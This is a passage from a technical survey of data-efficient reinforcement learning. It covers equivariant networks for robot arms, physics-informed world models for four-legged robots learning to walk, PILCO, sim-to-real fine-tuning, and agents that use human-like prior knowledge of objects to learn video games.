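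Their DQN chooses among 162 actions, each pairing one of nine sideways moves in a 3-by-3 grid with one of 18 combinations of the other three numbers. For each combination, the network outputs a 3-by-3 map of values, and its constrained layers make the map turn when the image turns. The grid lines up with itself only after quarter-turns, so the network uses four rotations. SAC can move sideways by any amount up to 5 cm along each axis, and its networks use eight rotations, 45 degrees apart.

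The estimate from SAC's critic should stay the same when the image and the action turn together, but not when only one of them does. A linear final layer that satisfies this constraint can only add up the features over all rotations, and that sum doesn't change if the image turns and the action doesn't. The critic could then fail to distinguish moving toward a block from moving away from it. Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking a maximum over the rotations, which isn't linear.

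### Constrained networks against rotated copies

The first tests used three simulated tasks: pulling two blocks together, picking up an object and opening a drawer. The agent got a reward only when it succeeded. A symmetry doesn't help an agent find its first reward, so before training the researchers added demonstrations by a hand-coded planner to the replay buffer, 100 episodes for DQN and 20 for SAC.

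The comparison agents used ordinary image networks of similar size. Some also trained on randomly cropped or shifted images, and FERM, a method designed for robot arms, learned to give differently cropped versions of an image similar features. In the SAC tests, all the agents stored four rotated copies of every transition, so the comparison agents' data included the symmetry too. The equivariant agent still learned much faster. Of the other agents, only FERM solved the block-pulling task, and none solved the other two. On four harder tasks, where the demonstrations also guided the policy directly, only the equivariant agent solved the hardest three. Agents that instead rotated their training images at random during each update also did worse than the equivariant agent.

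Wang and colleagues report these results as learning curves averaged over four runs. Most of the other methods never reached the equivariant agent's score, so we can't use the curves to calculate how many times fewer steps it needed. The curves do show that, on these tasks, training on rotated copies of the data was a poor substitute for building rotational symmetry into the network, although both approaches supply the same information.

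### Six hundred grasps on a physical arm

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Robot Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models*, trained a robot arm from scratch to grasp objects, without simulation or demonstrations. The agent sees a tray of objects from above, picks a position and an angle for the gripper, and gets a reward of 1 if the gripper closes on something. Each grasp is a single decision with no later states to plan for, so this is a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning problem.

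One network picks the position, and a second uses the area around it to pick the angle. The second network also has the gripper's symmetry built in. A gripper with two identical fingers makes the same grasp after a half-turn, so the network chooses among eight angles instead of 16.

Each run consisted of 600 attempts and took about an hour and a half. Zhu and colleagues then froze the network and tested it on objects it hadn't seen, with 100 grasps per set of objects in each of four runs. Both rivals had been designed for grasping, and both trained on randomly rotated and shifted images:

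| Method | Success, easier new objects | Success, harder new objects |
|---|---|---|
| VPG | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| FC-GQ-CNN | 82.8% | 74.3% |
| Equivariant networks | 95.0% | 87.0% |

In simulation, the equivariant agent did at least as well after 150 attempts as any competing method did after 1,500. Replacing its constrained layers with ordinary ones reduced performance more than any other change, and adding rotated images to the ordinary version recovered only part of the lost performance. Other parts of the design also mattered, so symmetry alone doesn't account for the saving in attempts.

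An earlier project by Pinto and Gupta had collected 50,000 grasps over 700 hours. The objects and equipment were different, so comparing those 700 hours with the 1.5 hours Zhu and colleagues needed doesn't measure the effect of symmetry. They also saved time by training the networks while the arm was moving, which raised the rate from about 230 grasps an hour to 400. At the old rate, 600 grasps would have taken 2.6 hours.

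### Learning whole tasks without a simulator

In *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) used equivariant SAC on a physical arm for tasks that take many steps. Each row of the table gives the success rate over 50 test episodes. The last column is for an agent that trained only in a simulator before controlling the arm.

| Task | Real steps | Time | Success | Success after training in simulation only |
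|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 2,000 | 45 min | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp objects from a pile | 2,000 | 45 min | 96% | 86% |
| Push a block to a target | 2,000 | 1 h | 92% | 70% |
| Put a block in a bowl | 4,000 | 2 h 40 min | 92% | 72% |

FERM learned to pick up a block much more slowly. It was ahead at first on the pile of objects but didn't converge to a good policy, and it failed to learn the last two tasks. The step counts don't include the time the arm spends putting the objects back after each episode, which was 107 of the 160 minutes in the bowl task.

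Pretraining in the simulator saved about 500 real steps on three of the tasks, but it hurt learning on the pushing task. In simulation, the agent had learned to press down on the block from above and slide it, which triggered the real arm's safety stop. This agent never recovered during training, while the one that started on the real arm learned to push from the side.

Wang, Jia and colleagues also tested in simulation which symmetries to build in. A network with only quarter-turns and reflections built in learned faster than one with every rotation, even though the table can turn by any angle. The researchers suspect this is because a finite group lets the network keep separate features for each rotation, which works well with standard components. Combining this network with stored copies of the data rotated to the angles in between worked best, with a substantial further improvement on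 the harder tasks.

Mazouz and colleagues followed their work on rings and cubes with two simulated arm tasks, stacking blocks and fitting a nut onto a peg. The agent that used symmetry earned more reward throughout training on both. This is weaker evidence that symmetry speeds up reinforcement learning, because both tasks started from a policy already trained by imitation. The symmetry came from describing observations and actions relative to the robot. The policy also used that description during imitation, so its advantage may have arisen before its first step in the environment. The results are shown as curves without step counts, and the caption mentions several random seeds, but the appendix lists one.

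### Symmetry inside world models and planners

A world model can also have rotational symmetry built in. After training on examples of the gripper pushing a block to the right, it can predict what happens when the gripper pushes the block forward.

The planner can still break the symmetry even if the model is perfectly equivariant, because agents like TD-MPC2 search by trying random action sequences in the model. Suppose these sequences include a good push to the right but no good push forward. If the scene turns so that the robot must push forward instead, the search will miss the solution. Zhao, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, solved this by adding every rotated copy of each random sequence to the search. They applied this method to TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, whose model, policy and value networks they also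 made equivariant.

On several simulated tasks, the new agent came close to the best possible score in a third to a half as many real steps as ordinary TD-MPC. The tasks included moving a two-joint arm to a target and steering balls through three-dimensional space without gravity. On the simplest task, a single point moving in a plane, the gain was slight. The largest group had 60 rotations, but the saving was far less than 60-fold. Larger groups of rotations in the plane took more computation and brought no further improvement. The baseline may have been at a disadvantage, because TD-MPC is sensitive to the number of warm-up episodes and neither agent got any in these tests.

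Those agents received positions and angles as numbers. With images, it is often hard to say what a symmetry does to the input. Turning a photograph of a car by 90 degrees on the page isn't the same as turning the car. Park, Biza and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, put an ordinary network in front of an equivariant world model and trained the two together. The front network is free to turn images into any features it likes, but the model behind it can predict well only if those features rotate in the expected way. For a transition from s to s′ under action a, with latent states z and z′, the loss is

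L = ‖T(z, a) − z′‖ + α max(β − ‖T(z, a) − z″‖, 0)

T is the equivariant model, z″ is the latent state of an unrelated image, and α and β are constants. The first term pulls the prediction toward the true outcome, and the second pushes it away from z″ so that the networks can't give every image the same latent state. Park and colleagues report better accuracy and generalization than with entirely ordinary or entirely equivariant models. They trained on recorded transitions and tested predictions but didn't train a policy, so their work doesn't show how many real steps such a model would save an agent.

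In *SWAP*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an equivariant world model together with a policy for a four-legged robot that has to jump and climb. The model resembles Dreamer's. Its latent state consists of pairs of numbers, and mirroring the scene from left to right swaps the two numbers in each pair. The policy takes the model's memory as an input and is also equivariant, so if the robot leads with its left leg on one obstacle, it will lead with its right on the mirror image. After training in simulation, the physical robot leapt a gap of 2.13 metres and climbed a platform 1.63 metres high, both records for a four-legged robot according to Lan and colleagues. Policies trained only on terrain that was uneven on one side also worked on its mirror image. These results don't measure how much experience the symmetry saved.

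*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a small equivariant world model with an ordinary one, both trained only on scenes facing within one quarter of the circle. Within that quarter, they predicted about equally well, although the equivariant model had 37,000 weights and the ordinary one 167,000. In the equivariant model, the distance between two latent states doesn't change when both scenes turn by the same angle. A planner that tries to reduce the distance to a goal will therefore rank actions in the same order in a turned scene, even if the model never saw a scene facing that direction.

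### Gravity, tilted cameras and obstacles

Real tasks rarely have a perfect symmetry. Gravity limits rotational symmetry to rotations about a vertical axis, because blocks that stay stacked on a level table slide off a tilted one. Mazouz and colleagues say their arm tasks have SE(3) symmetry, which includes every rotation in three dimensions, but this is correct only if the direction of gravity rotates with everything else.

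When a camera looks at the table from an angle, the task is still symmetric, but turning the image no longer corresponds to turning the table. The robot's own arm, if it is in view, doesn't turn with the objects either. In their tests on the physical arm, Wang and colleagues solved this problem by combining images from two tilted depth cameras into a three-dimensional picture of the scene and computing the view from directly above. A single colour camera doesn't provide enough information to compute that view exactly.

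Joint limits and obstacles break the symmetry in particular places. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (a different group from the one that studied search in MR.Q), analysed how far the damage spreads. A strictly equivariant agent behaves as if it lived in an averaged world, where each action's reward and outcome are the average over all rotated versions of the situation. Let ε_R be the difference between the true and averaged reward for a state-action pair, and ε_P the difference between the true and averaged probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. One update of the value estimate is then wrong by at most

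δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P

where V_max is the largest possible value. Because each update builds on other estimates, the error can spread, and the optimal values of the two worlds can differ by up to the largest δ divided by 1 − γ, even in states far from any obstacle.

For example, suppose a grid has quarter-turn symmetry and one wall that the agent's state doesn't include. The wall blocks a move that succeeds in the three rotated versions of that square. In the averaged world, the move succeeds three times out of four, so ε_P is 0.75 at the wall and 0.25 in the other three squares. The agent overestimates the blocked move and underestimates the other three. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, V_max is 100, δ at the wall is about 149, and the bound on the final error is about 14,900. No value in this world can exceed 100, so the bound is too loose to indicate the size of the harm and only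 shows how a local fault can affect the whole grid.

The wall breaks the symmetry because the state doesn't include it. On the ring, the mines were part of the state and rotated with everything else, so the symmetry was exact wherever they were placed. A designer can sometimes restore the symmetry by adding the obstacles to what the agent observes, but the agent must then learn from larger observations.

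A false symmetry also does little harm if the agent never encounters both versions of a situation. With a tilted camera, for instance, a rotated image may show a scene that could never occur, so the network's output for it doesn't matter. This may partly explain why Wang, Jia and colleagues found that equivariant networks can speed up learning even when the assumed symmetry sometimes fails.

### Using the symmetry only where it holds

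Earlier remedies used approximate equivariance, which relaxes the constraint everywhere, so the network favours equivariant answers but can deviate from them in any state. Chang and colleagues instead switch the constraint off in particular places, which they call partial equivariance. Their agent learns two models that predict the next state, one equivariant and one ordinary. Both can be accurate where the symmetry holds, but near an obstacle the equivariant model can only learn the average, so their predictions differ. A third network learns to recognise where this difference is unusually large. The agent uses ordinary policy and value networks there and equivariant ones everywhere else. It uses the two predictive models only to detect broken symmetry, not to plan.

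On a grid without obstacles, this agent matched a strictly equivariant DQN. As the number of obstacles grew, the strict agent's performance fell much faster than the other agents'. An approximately equivariant agent did only slightly better than an ordinary DQN, while the partially equivariant agent continued to do well. The strict agent did less badly when moves sometimes slipped at random, because it could get past an obstacle by luck.

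The results on simulated bodies depended on how badly the symmetry was broken:

- On Swimmer, whose symmetry is nearly exact, the strict and approximate agents finished highest and the partial one slightly lower.
- On a simple reaching task with an arm, all three did about equally well.
- On a harder reaching task, where the arm also had to match a target orientation and could hit its joint limits or the floor, the strict and approximate agents became unstable or collapsed. The partial agent stayed stable and scored highest.
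- On Ant the partial agent was clearly best. On Hopper it learned fastest, but ordinary SAC ended slightly higher.

The method takes more computation because it trains two sets of networks and the detector. It also helps little when something like gravity breaks the assumed symmetry everywhere, since the agent then uses its ordinary networks nearly all the time. Chang and colleagues tested it only with positions and angles as inputs, so it is unclear how well it would work with camera images.

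### More data or more structure

All of these savings are for small amounts of data, and a robot company with a thousand arms may not need them. Sutton, who designed Dyna, argued in the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use growing computation, namely search and learning, have repeatedly overtaken methods with human knowledge built in. The essay lists symmetries among the things researchers shouldn't build in. But it also gives modern image recognition as a success, and notes that the networks used there still have convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is a built-in symmetry, since it makes a network treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the image. So the history in the essay doesn't settle whether rotational symmetry is worth building in too.

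The grasping experiments give a little evidence from robots. Zhu and colleagues extended their simulated comparison from 1,500 attempts to 20,000, and the equivariant agent was still ahead of the other two at the end. But its success rate levelled off a little above 90%, about the same as other grasping methods reached with far larger datasets. The researchers call this disappointing because they had hoped faster learning would also lead to better grasping.

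Researchers who study scale usually plot error against the amount of data, and often find a curve of the form

error = A / Dᵅ

where D is the number of samples. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, with A setting its height (the offset) and α its slope. Symmetry could change either one. Suppose an ordinary network has A = 1 and α = 0.5. If symmetry halves A, the equivariant network needs a quarter as many samples to reach any given error, whether that takes a hundred samples or a billion. Now suppose instead that the ordinary network has α = 0.25 and symmetry raises it to 0.5. To reach an error of 0.1, the equivariant network needs 100 samples and the ordinary one 10,000, a factor of 100. For an error of 0.01, the factor is 10,000. With a better slope, built-in structure becomes more valuable as data grow.

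Theory suggests that both can happen. A group of eight rotations and reflections merges at most eight states into one, a fixed factor that improves only the offset. Symmetry under rotation by any angle removes a whole dimension from the problem. Mazouz and colleagues extend their bound to continuous states by dividing them into small cells and counting the cells. If each dimension has 100 divisions, removing one dimension cuts the number of cells by a factor of 100. With 1,000 divisions for greater precision, the factor is 1,000. As on the ring, though, the bound doesn't describe how neural networks learn.

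Two studies have measured these curves directly. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer needed less data, but an ordinary one could close that gap if it trained for long enough on augmented data. With equal compute, however, the equivariant transformer performed better at every budget tested. This steady lead shows a better offset over the tested range, but it isn't evidence of a better slope.

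Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of groups of atoms and the forces between them. As data, network size and computation increased, error fell faster for equivariant networks than for networks without built-in symmetry. It fell fastest for the equivariant networks with the most detailed geometric features. On this task, building in the symmetry became more valuable with scale.

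Both studies trained networks on fixed datasets with correct answers, not through reinforcement learning, where an agent's data depend on its policy. Symmetry could help more in reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns quickly at the start also collects useful experience sooner, but it could help less if the agent needs most of its real steps to find a first reward.

The symmetry of atoms is also exact, while a robot's is usually only approximate. If a strict constraint is slightly wrong, some error remains however much data the agent collects. Suppose symmetry halves A in the first example but leaves a permanent error of 0.01. The equivariant network is then better up to 2,500 samples, and the ordinary one is better beyond that. This may be a good trade for a robot that has to learn within an afternoon. With much more data, the designer would need to relax the constraint wherever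 the symmetry fails.

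## Four-legged robots that learn to walk: physics built in, learned or absent

An agent can use a symmetry to recognize that two situations are equivalent, but not to predict what will happen in either of them. An engineer who knows the mass and shape of each part of a robot can use equations of motion to calculate the robot's acceleration under any set of forces, and an agent that starts with these equations has less to learn. In three experiments, similar four-legged robots learned to walk in about an hour with a learned world model, 20 minutes with no model, and three minutes with a model that had the equations built in, though much of that difference has little to do with physics.

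### An hour, twenty minutes, three minutes

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran the second version of Dreamer on a Unitree A1, a robot with three motors per leg. The robot started on its back. After 5 minutes it could roll onto its feet, after 25 it could stand, and after about an hour it walked. The researchers moved it when it reached the edge of the training area, but it had to get up from falls by itself. With the same amount of training, SAC learned only to roll over. When the researchers then began pushing the Dreamer robot with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand the pushes or get up quickly. The paper shows a single training run.

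In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) also used an A1, but without a world model. Their agent was a version of SAC that makes 20 updates of its value networks per real step and regularizes them to keep their estimates sound, much as REDQ does with its ensemble. In all four runs on flat ground, the robot learned to walk in fewer than 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of data and 20 minutes of wall-clock time. Learning took about as long on a foam mattress, a deep layer of bark, a lawn and a hiking trail.

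Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, trained a Go1, another Unitree robot, for 18,000 time steps, or three minutes of movement. It averaged 0.98 metres per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam.

### Known equations, learned forces

The third method starts from the standard equation for a body made of rigid parts:

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = Bτ + JᵀFᵉ + τᵈ

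Here q is the robot's pose, q̇ its velocity and q̈ its acceleration. M describes how mass resists acceleration in each pose, C covers the forces that arise because the parts are moving, and G is gravity. On the right, B distributes the motor torques τ to the joints, Fᵉ is the force from the ground, J converts that force into its effect on the body and joints, and τᵈ is friction and damping. M, C, G and B follow from the robot's design, and the program can estimate τ from the commands it sends. A network has to learn the remaining terms, JᵀFᵉ + τᵈ.

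Suppose a 12 kg robot were a single mass that could only move up and down. Its equation of motion would be 12 z̈ + 12 × 9.8 = F, where z̈ is the body's upward acceleration and F is the push from the ground. If the body accelerates upward at 2 m/s², F must be about 142 newtons. A model with this equation built in has to learn only the push, whereas a black-box model has to learn how weight, mass and push combine.

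A real robot can't easily tell when and where each foot touches the ground. Levy and colleagues therefore don't model contacts separately. The network estimates the combined effect of contact and friction from the current state, the action and the last five states, which contain clues about the ground underfoot. To imagine a step, the program does the following:

1. It picks one network at random from an ensemble and gets its estimate of the unknown forces.
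2. It puts the estimate into the equation and calculates the next state.
3. It adds random noise, with a variance that the same network predicts.
4. It adds the result to the history and repeats.

Training compares four-step predictions with what the robot actually did. For a single measurement, the loss is

error² / σ² + ln σ²

where σ² is the predicted variance. With an error of 0.1, the loss is about −3.6 if σ is 0.1, about 91 if σ is 0.01, and 0.01 if σ is 1. The network therefore does best when its stated uncertainty matches its actual error. Predicting several steps also averages out sensor noise and the sudden jolt when a foot lands, so the learned forces are a smoothed version of the real ones.

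The policy learns with SAC on short model rollouts that branch from real states, as in MBPO. The rollouts grow from one step to 20 during training. Late in training, the program generates up to eight million imagined steps and makes 40,000 updates for every 1,000 real steps. The policy explores randomly only in the model. It always takes its average action on the robot, because random movements made the robot too erratic.

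Other physics-informed models build in a more general principle. A Lagrangian neural network learns the difference between kinetic and potential energy and derives the motion from it. A Hamiltonian network does something similar with total energy. Neither has to be given the robot's masses, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* that these approaches are limited to systems that conserve energy, and that they struggle with contact. A foot loses energy whenever it hits the ground. *STRIDE* (2026) combines a Lagrangian model of the body with a learned random correction. Like WIMLE's model, this correction can represent several distinct outcomes of a contact.

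### Removing the physics

To isolate the effect of the physics equations, Levy and colleagues replaced their model with a black-box one and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The black-box agent learned more slowly and reached a lower maximum reward. Training on four-step predictions helped the model with physics but made little difference to the black-box model.

The researchers ran this test only in simulation, and the simulator, Brax, also supplied M, C and G for the model, so the "known" terms were exact, which they never are on a real robot. A further test partly addresses this problem. When the researchers changed the mass of each part by up to 25% and the joint damping by up to 50% without updating the model, the agent learned about as well as before, because the learned forces made up for the errors. On data from the physical robot, the model with physics also predicted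 20 steps ahead much more accurately than the black-box model. But no physical robot learned to walk with the black-box version, so it is unknown how much experience the built-in physics saves on hardware.

Ordinary SAC needed 250 times as many steps in the same simulation. This figure overstates what physics contributes, because the full method also uses imagined data and makes far more updates per step.

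Huang and colleagues found a larger effect with a simulated humanoid. They pretrained two models on the same data, one with built-in physics and the other an MBPO-style ensemble, then used each to adapt a walking policy to a new simulator and a higher speed. The policy adapted with the physics model but failed with the ensemble, because random actions led to impossible predictions, such as wrong body heights, and the value estimates diverged.

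### Why the times don't give a ranking

| | *DayDreamer* | *A Walk in the Park* | Levy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Learned | None | Equations plus learned forces |
| Robot | A1 | A1 | Go1 |
| Task | Roll over, stand up, walk | Walk at a target speed | Walk as fast as possible |
| Actions | Joint angles | Joint angles close to a crouch | Adjustments to a built-in trot |
| Decisions per second | 20 | 20 | 100 |
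| Real steps | 72,000 | under 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Robot time | 1 hour | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |

The model-free agent and the one with physics used almost the same number of real steps. The gap in minutes comes mostly from the Go1 making five times as many decisions per second. Neither unit is quite fair, because a hundredth of a second of movement contains less new information than a twentieth. Counting steps therefore favours slow controllers, while counting minutes favours fast ones.

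Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, show the same effect without a world model. Their HoneyBadger robot also trained for 20,000 steps, but at 40 decisions per second, so it collected about eight minutes of data. Including resets and safety stops, their agent's runs on this task took 17 to 30 minutes. Its best speed indoors was 0.85 m/s. Similarly, the three minutes for the Go1 exclude the computation between batches of data, and Huang and colleagues describe learning from scratch with that method as extremely slow in wall-clock time.

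Designers also build knowledge into the robots' actions. The Go1 started with a gait generator, a program that made it trot on the spot, and its policy only had to shift the feet and adjust the height. In simulation, Bohlinger and colleagues found that a similar gait generator prevented all falls but halved the top speed. The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* had no gait generator, but its joints could move only within a narrow range around a crouch. In simulation, the agent made no progress without this limit, so the "model-free" result also depends on the designer's knowledge. The DayDreamer robot had to roll over, which probably requires larger movements than that range allows.

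The rewards and sensors also differed. Wu and colleagues used a reward with five parts, for being upright, for the positions of the hips, shoulders and knees, and for moving forward. Each part counted only once the earlier ones were mostly satisfied, so the reward guided the robot through the task in stages. Smith and colleagues rewarded forward speed, with a small penalty for turning. Levy and colleagues combined 11 reward terms and measured the robot's speed with a motion-capture system in the laboratory. Smith and colleagues estimated speed from onboard sensors, which was less accurate but let them train outdoors. When their robot fell, a policy from an earlier project put it back on its feet.

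The comparison still shows that a robot can learn to walk in about 20,000 steps with neither a world model nor equations of motion, provided that its range of movement is well chosen. It also shows that a robot with a general world model can learn a longer task with less help, although one run compared with plain SAC is weak evidence that the model was necessary. The evidence for building in physics comes from the tests in which researchers changed only the model, where the models with built-in physics did clearly better.

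### A pole, a cart and an assumption of smoothness

Much weaker knowledge can be enough for a small problem. PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, learned to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it, using only seconds of data and no equations of motion. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) tests PILCO with three-second episodes and ten decisions per second, so each episode yields 30 transitions.

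PILCO's world model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar states and actions have similar outcomes. A common choice is to give the outcomes at two inputs a distance d apart a correlation of

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. One exact observation then removes 78% of the variance at a distance of half ℓ, but only about 0.01% at three times ℓ. Near its data the model is confident, and far away it reports that it knows almost nothing.

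*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) describes how the algorithm uses this model:

1. Fit the model to all the transitions so far.
2. Predict the whole episode under the current policy as a spread of possible states at each step. After every step, replace the spread with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance.
3. Calculate the expected cost over this spread, and adjust the policy to lower it.
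4. Run the new policy on the cart, add the data and start again.

PILCO's treatment of uncertainty makes it less likely to exploit its model's errors, because a plan that relies on poorly known states looks less certain to succeed. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) attributes PILCO's learning speed to this treatment.

The method is hard to extend to a walking robot. The computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of transitions. Ten episodes of the cart give 300 transitions, while the Go1's run gave 18,000, which would take 216,000 times as much computation. The Go1's state and action together have 45 dimensions, compared with five for the cart, and with so many dimensions a new situation is rarely close to an old one. The assumption of smoothness also fails when a foot hits the ground, because a tiny difference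 in height determines whether there is any force.

### Starting from a simulator

Most legged robots learn to walk in simulation rather than on hardware. Bohlinger and colleagues point out that the most agile gaits come from running PPO on thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once. The simulator is in effect a handwritten world model, including the physics of contact. Designers randomly vary its friction, masses and other properties so that the policy can cope with a real robot that matches none of the copies exactly. Smith and colleagues cite a run by Rudin and colleagues that fitted 80 hours of simulated walking into 20 minutes and produced a policy with no training steps on a real robot.

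Since 2024, much of the work on real data has therefore aimed to correct simulator errors. Huang and colleagues pretrained a humanoid's policy and a physics-based model in simulation. The policy failed at first on the physical robot, then improved with 80 to 590 seconds of real data, though the process took several hours. Without pretraining, a simulated version of the humanoid trained with the same kind of model mostly learned to stand still.

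*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) moved the physics out of the model and into its training data. Its agent, SimDist, learns a latent world model from simulated experience and searches with it. On the real robot, only the part that predicts the next latent state continues to learn, while the reward and value estimates stay fixed. On a Teflon-covered slope, the model at first predicted that the feet would grip. After fine-tuning, it predicted the slips, and the robot got further. The four tasks, two with a four-legged robot and two with an arm, each took 15 to 30 minutes of real data, and SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method.

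In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a learned model on recordings from a two-legged robot, then improved the policy entirely inside that model. Their tests included an oiled floor and a load equal to 80% of the robot's weight.

Some reported times are even shorter. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, trained four-legged robots from a few seconds of recorded walking. Those robots imitated a gait that already worked, whereas the Go1 had to learn to move forward by trial and error.

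A black-box model can also produce policies that work on hardware if it has enough simulated data. *Robotic World Model* (2025) trained policies inside such a model and ran them on a four-legged ANYmal D and a humanoid. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested how robust this approach is on a simulated ANYmal D. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from a different physics engine. All 18 predicted the robot's movements in that engine better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Policies from every model that Singh trained from scratch fell or stood still. Most of these models learned from a released recording that contains 200 seconds of steady trotting and no falls, which may partly explain the failures. The Go1's model also learned from only minutes of data, but that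 data included the robot's early falls.

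## Games learned in minutes with built-in knowledge of objects

The equations in the Go1's model apply only to machines whose masses and shapes an engineer already knows. Nobody has such data for an unfamiliar video game, yet most people learn to play one within minutes. They already know, for example, that scenes are made up of objects and that similar objects behave alike. A designer can also build this kind of general knowledge into an agent.

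### What players already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps people by altering a game so that players could not rely on it. In the original game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and opens a door. Players got no instructions, and the only reward came at the end. The researchers changed how the game looked or responded but kept the same layout and goal. A new group of 120 people played each version.

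| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
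| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to only about three minutes.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important knowledge is also the most general. They rank the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating first, and the idea that things that look alike behave alike second. This ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because the two slowest versions, apart from the one that hides everything, each combine two changes. Decoys add 3.4 minutes to the version with plain blocks, and varied platforms add 2.9 to the one with textured space. Plain blocks alone add 2.5 minutes and textured space alone adds 2.9, so the four changes slow players by similar amounts. Adding all four to the time for the original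 game gives 13.5 minutes, but players took 20 when everything was hidden, perhaps because they normally use one clue to make up for the lack of another.

To check whether the changes had simply made the images harder to process, the researchers made the same kinds of changes to a smaller game of the same type and trained a curiosity-driven agent on each version. The agent's learning time stayed about the same, except that it nearly doubled when similar things no longer looked alike. The agent's convolutional network has that kind of similarity built in.

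In the unaltered version of this smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, over a thousand times as many. Hiding all the visual clues slowed people elevenfold in the large game. If it had the same effect here, they would still be more than a hundred times as efficient as the agent. Visual knowledge therefore explains only part of why people learn faster. The rest may come from knowledge the players still had, such as how things fall and that games have goals, or from better ways of learning.

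Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a game with a princess and several invisible rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning the rules of a game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave an agent, EMPA, much of this knowledge from the start. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Its world model is a short program in a language for describing video games. The program specifies how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and which type has to disappear for the player to win or lose. For example, a player might pick up diamonds by touching them and win when none are left.

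EMPA scores each possible set of rules θ by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here s and a are the states and actions so far. All sets of rules start out equally likely, so their ranking depends on how well each predicts what happened. With ten types of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. EMPA avoids comparing them one by one by learning about movement, collisions and winning separately. It also assumes that the same collision always has the same effect, so it can often learn a rule from a single contact.

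This also guides EMPA's exploration. It plans to bring together any two types of object it hasn't yet seen touch. If it picks up a key, it tries the other objects again, since a door may now open. Symmetries and most world models don't help an agent find its first reward, but EMPA has a reason to visit the key and the door before either has led to a reward. To reach its goals, it searches through imagined game states, with extra credit for partial progress and for getting closer to a useful object.

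Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games of four to six levels each. Everyone saw the objects as plain coloured blocks, to hide what they stood for. The measure of efficiency was

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two thirds of the games, and within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN that learned from images, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. Rainbow did no better on average. In a puzzle called Bait, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the others.

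The measure behind these ratios penalizes unfinished levels twice, so the ratios don't directly compare step counts. An agent that completes half the levels in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the score. The other agents' settings also made fast learning impossible. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, but Rainbow collected 20,000 steps before it began to learn, and the best version of Double DQN reduced its random exploration over 100,000 steps. Tsividis and colleagues say they intended these agents to show how much human-like knowledge could be worth, not to be serious competitors.

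EMPA also started with a lot of information that the others had to learn. The researchers gave it the identity of the object it controlled and of the walls, and its rule language was a subset of the language the games were written in. This is close to the assumption in the theorem by Young and colleagues that the true world is on the learner's list. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether EMPA would work as well in games that fit its language less closely.

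Besides this built-in knowledge, EMPA needed its exploration and planning methods. When the researchers replaced its targeted exploration with random actions, or removed parts of its planner, it failed to win many of the games, about as often as Double DQN.

### Blobs that move in straight lines

Heins and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, presented an agent of the same name that assumes less and works from the image. Its world model has four parts, none of which is a neural network:

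1. The first assigns every pixel to an object by colour and position. Each object is a blob with a position, a colour, a width and a height.
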